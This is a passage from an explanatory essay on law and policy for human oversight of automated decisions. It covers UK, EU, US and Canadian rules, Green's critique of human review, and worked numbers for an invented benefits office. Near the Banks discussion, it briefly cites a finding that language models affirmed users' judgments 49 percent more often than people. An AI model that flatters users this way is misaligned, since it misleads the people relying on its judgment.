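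An April 2026 study in *Science* came closer to practice by testing an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave the model cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three moments, from triage to admission. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers couldn't affect their care. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from epocrates, advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until trials follow patients forward in time.

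Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that human judgment is the safer default in diagnosis. They are weaker evidence about benefits decisions. Doctors can often find out later what a patient really had, but whether a family is in "hardship" depends partly on what the benefits office means by the word, so there may be no settled answer against which to compare the machine and the caseworker.

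### UK law since February 2026

The United Kingdom has written much of this view into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR the country kept after Brexit, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026.

The UK rules generally permit solely automated significant decisions, whereas the EU's Article 22 starts by prohibiting them. Organisations in the UK can therefore justify such decisions on more grounds. A UK letting agency that rejects would-be tenants by score, for example, no longer has to show a contract, consent or a specific law. It can rely on its "legitimate interests", provided that the tenants' own interests don't outweigh them.

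Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. An organisation may use them in such a decision only if:

- the person has given explicit consent; or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

If the invented office were British, it could therefore automate a payment that depends on income and number of children much more easily than one that depends on disability. Article 22B also bars automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which an organisation doesn't have to weigh its interests against the person's.

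In return for the general permission, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must:

1. give the person information about the decision;
2. let them make representations, meaning that they can put their side of the case;
3. let them obtain human intervention; and
4. let them contest the decision.

The third goes beyond Huq's argument, which gives no reason why a well-calibrated machine shouldn't also decide the appeal. British law still requires a person at that stage.

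None of the four duties applies if a person had a meaningful part in the original decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for the association of London's local councils, explains that under this law human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and is also one of the things an organisation must provide when it does. A council can therefore either have a real reviewer involved before it makes the decision or offer one afterwards. If the reviewer only signs off the machine's result, the council has done neither, but the resident may find that hard to prove.

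Peers raised a similar worry while the bill was before Parliament. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate (2025), the minister, Baroness Jones, had said that decisions made predominantly by machine inherently involve meaningful human oversight. A critic replied that the bill didn't clearly define meaningful human involvement, and wanted the safeguards to cover predominantly automated decisions too.

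Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and as a significant decision. Ministers presented this power as a way to keep up with technology. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that it could let a government waive the restrictions for systems that nobody can influence in practice.

Organisations also need to know what the four duties mean in practice. The regulator, the ICO, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026, almost two months after the articles took effect. It has chapters on what information to provide and how to let people contest a decision. In June 2026 the guidance was still a draft, and the ICO had not yet developed the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions that the guidance is meant to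 inform.

The EU has not taken this approach so far. The European Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22 as a list of permissions does not appear to have become law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described the article as a restriction in mid-October.

### Employers who didn't know they were automating

The safeguards are of little use if the organisation doesn't realise that it has to provide them. In *Recruitment rewired*, its report on hiring, the ICO found signs of this among the more than 30 employers it talked to between March 2025 and January 2026. Many were probably making solely automated decisions with significant effects on candidates, and the ICO concluded that they needed more safeguards than they seemed to have.

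The lawyers' commentary in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says employers don't tell candidates about automated decisions because they don't know they are making them. An employer that wrongly believes a manager rejected a candidate won't tell her that a machine did. She can't ask for human intervention because she also thinks a human made the decision.

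The ICO told employers to inform candidates better, monitor their tools for bias, and treat everyone at the same stage of hiring alike. If a manager really considers some candidates, the others in that round should get the same consideration.

The employers volunteered for these talks, and the ICO stresses that it did not conduct an audit or an investigation, so its findings can't show how common the problem is across the economy. Practice elsewhere may well be worse, because a company with something to hide would have had little reason to volunteer.

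The ICO's surveys give this view some support. Respondents accepted that automation can make choices fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. They were warier of tools that profile a candidate's personality or behaviour, such as online behavioural assessments. They seem to care at least as much about what the machine judges as about whether a person is present.

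### Objections in Parliament

Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that the new Act and the government's commercial outlook on AI had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. Her strongest example was the transplant benefit score, which helps determine who is offered a liver. The account comes from the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), which the witnesses had had no chance to correct.

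Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a transplant, was not being offered one. She and her family discovered the score through their own research and found that changing other data about her did not change the result. According to Carlo, the obstacle was her age, because the tool favoured older patients. Carlo said no human oversaw the score, there was no appeals process, and nobody had fully informed the patients.

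A defender of automation can argue that a national score may be fairer than leaving surgeons to argue for their own patients. The defender can also argue that the case calls for what this view demands, notice and a way to challenge the result, but an individual appeal would have been an odd remedy here. Livers are scarce, so moving one young patient up the list would have moved somebody else down and left the other young patients where they were. If the score undervalued the young, the remedy was to re-examine it, as Huq recommends. The possible flaw came to light only because one patient was unusually determined.

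The "decimated" charge seems too strong for some decisions and fair for others. A person whom a bank refuses online had little prior protection under the old law either, because the bank could often rely on the contract exception. She also keeps her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The would-be tenant has lost more, because the agency used to need one of the three exceptions and now needs only a legitimate interest.

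The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights ended its inquiry with *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee heard that people often don't know that AI is affecting them, and found that gaps in the law would leave some people without redress. It also criticised developers' freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions and said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement.

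Rijo (2026) writes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the report's 20 recommendations include a duty to state when a system with significant effects is in use and to give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose. The committee also wants a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems.

A supporter of contestable automation could readily accept the disclosure duty, since nobody can use a right to contest without it. Prior approval departs further from this view, because it would protect people who never complain. The committee's remark about the human in the loop also applies to appeals. As Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee wants a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. An appeal officer who sees "refused, score 0.1" at the top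 of the file may find this as hard as a caseworker does.

The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, when Carlo and nine others signed the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which asked the prime minister for an AI bill. The ministers' earlier assurances about the Act are therefore the closest to an official answer.

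### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, says the person affected may need to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge its role, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. He adds that people may learn little about their own case from a general account of how a system works.

Knowing that a machine decided matters more in some settings than in others. A claimant can usually appeal a refusal of benefits whether a person or a machine made it. A rejected job applicant generally has no such appeal, so the right to contest an automated decision may be her only recourse, and she can use it only if she knows the decision was automated. She also needs to know soon, because if she finds out a month later, the employer will probably have filled the job even if she wins her challenge.

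Even where people know, some errors go uncorrected at every later step. Suppose that 2,500 of the invented office's 5,000 errors are wrongful refusals. Half of those claimants, 1,250 people, can tell from the letter what went wrong. Of these, 40 percent, or 500, have the time and confidence to appeal, and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of their cases. The office therefore corrects 400 wrongful refusals and leaves 2,100 in place. These rates are invented, but none is absurdly low.

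The office could raise each of these rates. Its letter could say "we used a monthly income of €2,400; is this right?" instead of describing an algorithm. It could let people appeal by ticking a box, and hide the score from the reviewer until she has formed her own view. If 90 percent of the people wrongly refused then understood the mistake, 60 percent of those appealed, and the reviewer corrected 90 percent of their cases, the office would put right about 1,215 refusals, three times as many as before. But more than half of the wrongful refusals would still stand, and they would probably fall mostly on people who are ill, read poorly or have learned not to expect much from officials.

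The other 2,500 errors are wrongful payments, and a claimant who receives too much has little reason to appeal. She may not know about the mistake until the office asks for the money back. An office that learns of errors only from complaints will miss nearly all of these, and could conclude from the low number of appeals that its system works.

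## The view that the institution, not the reviewer, must answer for the system

Caseworkers are not at fault when their office takes a low number of appeals as proof that its system works. The office's leaders chose the system, set the threshold and decided how many reviewers to hire. Some people therefore think these leaders should bear the heaviest legal duties. They say an institution should have to show, before it uses a system, that the system suits the decision and that any human checks on it work. If the system then does harm, the institution's leaders should have to answer for it.

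### What 41 policies ask of people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means a person's judgment when a system produces an output about somebody, which excludes later audits. He sorted the documents by the principle each stresses.

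| Principle | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green sought these out because the tools were controversial, so the proportions in the table don't describe policy in general. But the documents show how agencies defend such tools. Allegheny County's child welfare department uses a score that predicts which children the authorities will remove from their homes. The department argued that the score had few, if any, unintended ill effects because its workers were willing to use their discretion.

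Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies ask. He cites experiments in which reviewers accepted wrong outputs and overrode right ones. Independently of these experiments, he argues that an agency usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

That argument is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the system sees. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant can add information the system lacks, even if it predicts better than she does. Green mentions a study in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, but he thinks such results are unusual enough that an agency should have to prove them rather than assume them.

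His other objection is that requiring a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, so it required a written list of warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it is, the court's worries about its quality remain.

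The dilemma leaves out one possibility, that a score could lead a judge to read a file more carefully without itself justifying the sentence. But the court had no evidence that judges use scores in this way. Green advises that if officials distrust a system so much that they want staff to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it. And if a system is unjust for some reason other than its errors, such as the surveillance it makes possible, even perfect reviewers would only make it harder to oppose.

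### Who takes the blame

When such a system fails, its reviewer can become Elish's "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for other people's choices. Green cites a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the technology blamed the police officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

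Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, so an investigator would have to reject 24 matches for every one she kept. His defence isn't absurd, since police can use a poor source of leads safely if they check every lead. But he and the vendors were the ones who had given this source to busy detectives, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents, although such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces. Green wouldn't excuse operators altogether, but he would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking the agency expected.

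The same test would protect the caseworker at the invented benefits office who has 72 seconds for each claim. If she approves a wrong refusal, the file shows her name but not that of the director who assigned her 400 claims a day.

### What the office would have to do before launch

Green proposes that before an agency uses a system for high-stakes decisions, it must justify the system in writing, and the public or an elected body must review and approve the justification.

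The benefits office would first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that no degree of accuracy or oversight could make it acceptable. Green gives police facial recognition as an example. Paying benefits by computer probably doesn't cross such a line, so the office would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the system, two questions that Green combines in a grid. A trustworthy system must have passed rigorous tests on the task at hand, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection. The tests must be stricter when the stakes are higher.

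| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | Mainly or only people decide; the system helps where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy system** | Mainly or only the system decides | Mainly or only people decide; the system helps where research shows a benefit |

The system gets 2 percent of the office's 90,000 routine claims wrong, so those claims could fall in the bottom left cell. It gets 32 percent of the 10,000 hardship claims wrong. Those belong in the top right cell, and the office couldn't use the system for them at all. If the software company later cut that rate to 5 percent, the hardship claims would move down a cell, but people would still make the decisions, because under Green's scheme accuracy alone is never enough to let a machine decide cases that call for judgment.

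If the office also wants caseworkers to approve the routine decisions, Green would require evidence that their approval helps, from trials first with laypeople and then with caseworkers. Their approval could fail this test even if they catch many errors. If caseworkers correct 40 percent of the system's 1,800 wrong routine decisions, they remove 720 errors. But if they also overturn 1 percent of its 88,200 right ones, they add 882 errors, which more than cancels the benefit. Overturning half a percent would add only 441, so their approval would still reduce the total.

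A trial with 200 right decisions would be too small to distinguish these cases, because caseworkers would overturn about two in one case and one in the other. With 4,000 right decisions, they would overturn about 40 or 20, a difference the office could rely on. Reviewing 4,000 claims at six minutes each would take five caseworkers two weeks, and somebody would first have to establish the correct answer to each claim. The cost would be significant, but small compared with paying for years of reviews that make the results worse.

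The office would also have to plan how to monitor its reviewers after launch, for example by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities. Then it would publish the whole justification. Green suggests two existing models for the approval process. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants surveillance technology must report on its uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report in public before voting. State and federal agencies could instead follow the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final version responds to them. Courts often review whether the agency did so.

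Either model would give the public a say in setting the threshold, a choice over which neither the software company nor the office's statisticians have special authority.

### Saying what the reviewer is for

A reviewer should be tested on the role she was given, which may not be to improve accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want rule-makers to say which role they intend the human to play. If an office employs a caseworker to catch errors, it should count the errors she catches. If it employs her so that claimants can speak to someone before a refusal, she could do that job well without improving accuracy at all, so the office should find out whether claimants got to speak and whether she listened. If the office never states her role, it can defend her work by whichever standard she happens to meet.

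Laux, who with Baum proposed the causal test for being in the loop, uses "institutionalised distrust" to mean designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Democracies make the same assumption about officials, so they have elections, courts and divided powers. At the benefits office, institutionalised distrust could mean that a second person rechecks a sample of each caseworker's approvals, or that the manager who has to cut spending doesn't also decide how many refusals a reviewer may overturn.

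Distrust of individual reviewers can go too far if it leaves each of them working alone. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relations among the people around the system, including between its users and its developers. Professionals learn much of what they know from each other, and a score that looks certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. Two caseworkers who have each seen a few strange refusals of weekly-paid claimants might recognise the pattern if they still discussed their cases. If one of them could also call the software company, she might learn that the system is designed for monthly figures.

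Banks supports the worry about isolation with a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49 percent more often than people did. This is weak evidence about a system that produces only a number. She otherwise draws mainly on sociology and on research into expertise in fields such as radiology and policing, so it is still unclear how many more errors a closely knit office would catch. If she is right, though, Green's trials should test caseworkers in the groups they will work in, because a check that would succeed in a real office could fail in a trial where each person sits alone with a screen.

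### The US rules for high-impact AI

American federal agencies already work under rules that resemble part of Green's scheme. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), imposes extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used to decide who gets federal benefits or to detect benefit fraud, and a system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

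An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

1. test it before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system and the signature of the official who accepts the risk;
3. monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
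6. offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; and
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply and had to stop any use that didn't. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

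The signature modestly addresses the moral crumple zone by attaching a name to the decision to use the system. Otherwise, the rules fall well short of Green's proposal. They require training for operators but no proof that the operators catch errors. The independent reviewer works for the agency, and the public can comment on a system but can't refuse it. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would not cover an American version of Kela's system, even though a programmer who misreads a benefits rule can harm as many people as a badly trained model.

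### What agencies had done by late 2026

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies in the government's inventory for 2025. About 12 percent of them, or roughly 430, were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies presumed another 110 were high-impact but then decided they were not.

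For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies around the April deadline what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

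Some agencies relabelled their systems instead. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft office assistants weren't high-impact after all, which seems reasonable, but other changes are harder to defend. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), when Homeland Security finally updated its inventory in July, its border agency downgraded a tool that checks travellers' identities without giving a reason, and erased the safeguards it had previously listed. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", where the exemption applies, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

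ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond. The duty to stop failing systems may have contributed, but FedScoop's only explanation was an outside analyst's guess that the score hadn't helped as intended. The public inventories don't show whether an agency dropped a tool because it failed the required practices or because nobody used it.

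Much of the relabelling depends on the words "principal basis". In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026), OPM, the government's personnel office, told agencies that AI used to screen résumés or recommend candidates generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and justifies the decision by them. The agency can then skip the minimum practices. But OPM treats a tool as high-impact if officials in practice approve its outputs without looking at the underlying record.

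Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). His worry is well founded. OPM wants agencies to check the AI's accuracy by sampling and officials to cite the application material behind their decisions, but an official can cite every document mentioned in an AI summary and never notice one that the summary omitted. Green objects to this pattern, in which the presence of a reviewer excuses an agency from examining the system. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that an easier test would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

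Outside scrutiny has caught some of this. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found in September that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and hadn't convened its AI governance board. The agency was also running a pilot, missing from its inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six recommendations, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An agency that classifies its own systems needs an auditor with access to its files and no stake in its projects.

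### Delay, private firms and the single case

Public approval takes time, and waiting does harm if the new system is better than the process it would replace. Suppose officials working by hand get 8 percent of the invented office's 100,000 claims a year wrong, and the system would get 5 percent wrong. Each month of delay then leads to 250 more wrong decisions. If the system would instead get 11 percent wrong, each month of delay prevents 250. The office can't know which error rate is right until it has run its tests, so the months spent on testing are easy to defend.

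The months spent on hearings are harder to defend. Green would require hearings only for high-stakes uses, and an office could seek approval again only when the system changes significantly, which is when OMB requires a new assessment. But he concedes that nobody has worked out how to get robust public participation. People who depend on benefits may be the least able to attend a council meeting, and a majority could approve a threshold that is harsh on unpopular claimants. Public approval makes the choice legitimate in one sense, but it doesn't make the choice fair, so it can't replace laws against discrimination.

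The scheme also fits private firms badly, because a bank has no electorate or city council. It could still submit a written justification to a regulator, much as the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants for high-risk systems, but the approval would be expert rather than democratic. Companies that sell to public agencies are easier to reach. Under Green's conditions, the benefits office couldn't trust a score whose maker kept the method secret, as SCHUFA did. OMB is more lenient and lets an agency without access to a system's code or data test the system by sending queries and observing the answers.

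Finally, approval before launch can't replace a legal right to contest the result, because a system can pass every test and still decide some claims wrongly. The office might win approval to automate its routine claims and then get 1,800 of them wrong each year, and no public hearing would review those errors. Green still allows human review where evidence supports it, and the federal rules include appeals. But M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't use it to demand the appeal that it directs the agency to offer.

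Agencies may also be tempted to adopt only the cheaper half of this view. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. He would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. His precautions are sensible, and he was talking about IT work rather than benefits. But a short-staffed benefits office could cite Green's doubts about reviewers as a reason to dismiss them, and never publish the justification that he wants first.

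## Which decisions machines may and may not make

Some people draw red lines like Green's and would bar machines from making a few decisions, even if the machines made fewer mistakes than any official. They disagree with Huq, who would base the limits on a tool's technical capabilities.

### The case for closing some decisions

One reason to bar machines from a decision is that nobody can undo it. If the invented benefits office wrongly stops a payment, it can pay the arrears later, but a family evicted in the meantime may not get its flat back. Suppose a system gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong and later review corrects 80 percent of those errors, leaving 1 percent of decisions wrong. If review couldn't correct any errors, the system would need an error rate of 1 percent to wrong as few people. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to require more accuracy or to check decisions before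 they take effect, but it doesn't justify excluding a machine that is accurate enough. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Some automatic defibrillators read a patient's heart rhythm and deliver a shock without anyone pressing a button, and few people would want them to wait for a cardiologist's approval.

Mercy is harder to automate, even with an accurate model. A caseworker who lets a widow keep an overpayment accepts that the rule requires her to repay it but chooses not to enforce it. A model trained on past waivers might predict them well, but it would only give the office a longer rule, which would not help a claimant with a reason nobody had given before. However, discretion also allows prejudice, and officials may show most mercy to people who plead well. An office could sensibly write down its common grounds for waivers, let software apply those, and have a person hear all other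 pleas.

A third ground is public authority. Legislatures give particular officials the power to tax, punish or take a child into care, and courts and parliaments can question those officials. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to excuse him from interest on his tax debt. He lost because most of the judges held that the tax office had made no decision to excuse him, as no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A legislature can also authorise machine decisions. Australia's social security law lets the responsible official arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the official's own, so the official is legally responsible even if nobody has thought about the case.

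Of the three, only mercy gives much reason to exclude a machine however accurate it is, and mercy matters most when the state punishes someone or takes something it can't give back. The set of decisions closed to machines should probably be small, and most benefits decisions fall outside it.

### The use of force

The case for barring machines from a decision is strongest when the decision is whether to kill someone in war. Nobody can reverse a killing, and a soldier may spare an enemy whom the law would allow her to kill.

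The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reported that President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which could apply to anything from missiles to chatbots.

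Even a signed version of Bessent's sentence would settle little, because "involved" describes both an officer who approves each target and one who has four seconds to call off a drone that has chosen its own. According to the White House's written account of their November 2024 meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That earlier statement was narrower and firmer because it named the decision, so each side can at least tell what the other has promised.

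### The EU's bans and its high-risk list

The EU's AI Act draws its lines by listing uses. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans some outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The 2024 text contained eight bans. Four of them come close to decisions about individuals:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from;
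- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or their personality traits;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons; and
- sorting people by their bodily features to deduce things like race, religion or sexual orientation.

The others cover manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

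These bans are narrower than someone who wants some decisions closed to machines would like. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so police may still use a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act doesn't ban AI in the courtroom. Its preamble says that a judge's final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", but its articles merely classify systems that help judges as high-risk.

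High-risk uses are legal under the EU AI Act if the provider and deployer meet duties such as those on human oversight in Articles 14 and 26. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarizes as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entry on public benefits covers systems that authorities use to assess who is eligible and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

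Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a software company can't avoid the list by having an official take the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft holds that adding a person to the process "has no effect on the classification" of a system. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a system's class depends on its purpose and the area in which it operates, and a person at the end of the process changes neither. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it can't also exempt a system from that class.

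Under the GDPR's Article 22, the UK rules and California's SB 947, by contrast, an organisation can shed duties by giving a person a larger part in the decision, which encourages organisations to exaggerate that part. The Commission's approach removes this incentive, but it puts the same duties on an office whose caseworkers study every file as on one whose caseworkers study none. That drawback seems worth accepting, because an outsider can check what a system is for much more easily than how hard a caseworker thinks. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act.

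### Reserving the harmful outcome for people

Some laws allow machines to make favourable decisions about people but require a person to make adverse ones. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, does this for people who find work through apps. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

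The rule goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exception for contracts or consent. It also covers self-employed workers, whom SB 947 leaves out. Under this rule, Uber couldn't have defended automatic suspensions as too brief to be significant. Without the words "equivalent harm", a platform could leave a driver's account open but stop offering her rides.

Several US states have similar rules for medical care. Health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, and won't pay if they decide it isn't. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred their software from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so. A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids automated systems to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, in force since July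 2026, instead requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial personally and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

These laws would be useful even if the physicians never changed an outcome, because they make refusing care more expensive. An insurer saves money by refusing care, and software lets it refuse thousands of requests at almost no cost. If every refusal takes twenty minutes of a physician's time, the insurer has a reason to approve the doubtful cases. This holds even if doctors judge no better than software, which is possible given how well AI has done on diagnosis.

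The approach has a weakness, though. Suppose an insurer's software approves 8,500 of 10,000 requests and the other 1,500 go to physicians. Each physician then knows that the software did not approve any of the files she receives, which is in effect an unwritten recommendation. The Texas wording could arguably apply to this arrangement, but the California wording probably doesn't, as long as the physician makes the determination.

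### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to score each system they plan to use, and the score determines whether a person must make the final decision. The government has no list of decisions that machines may not make. It last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, to make systems more transparent, strengthen testing and monitoring, and make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, notes that older systems had a year to comply.

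Canada's directive covers any technology that helps or replaces an official's judgment in a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Unlike the American memorandum M-25-21, it includes software that only follows written rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, a point on which Canada and the European Commission agree.

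A department begins with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department must:

1. complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase;
2. add up the risk points, and deduct 15 percent of the total if it has earned at least 80 percent of the mitigation points;
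3. express the result as a percentage of 169, which gives the impact level;
4. meet the directive's requirements for that level; and
5. complete the questionnaire again before launch, to reflect the system it actually built, and publish the results.

It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Score | Who may make the final decision | Expert reviewers |
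|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | 0–25% | The system | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | The system | At least one |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | 51–75% | Only a person | At least one |
| IV | Very high; permanent | 76–100% | Only a person | At least two |

The human role changes between Levels II and III. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published in November, still states this rule. At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which a person steps in before the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposal that preceded the latest amendment, described both roles. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would review its outputs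 for accuracy and appropriateness and make the final decision.

Other duties also grow with the level. The deputy head, a department's most senior civil servant, must approve a Level III system before launch, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit must receive a meaningful explanation with the decision. Under the proposal, that explanation would include the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. The proposal would also require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and to act on what they found.

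### Two decisions at the benefits office

Suppose the invented benefits office is a Canadian federal agency that plans to automate two decisions: granting a routine claim and cutting off a household it suspects of fraud.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the questions that separate decisions machines may make from those they may not. The office must judge, for example, whether the effects are reversible, how long they could last, and how badly they could affect a person's rights, dignity, health and economic interests. It must also say whether the decision calls for discretion and what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. A wrongly granted claim costs the office money, which it can usually try to reclaim, but a household wrongly cut off may miss its rent, go into debt and be suspected of fraud for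 years.

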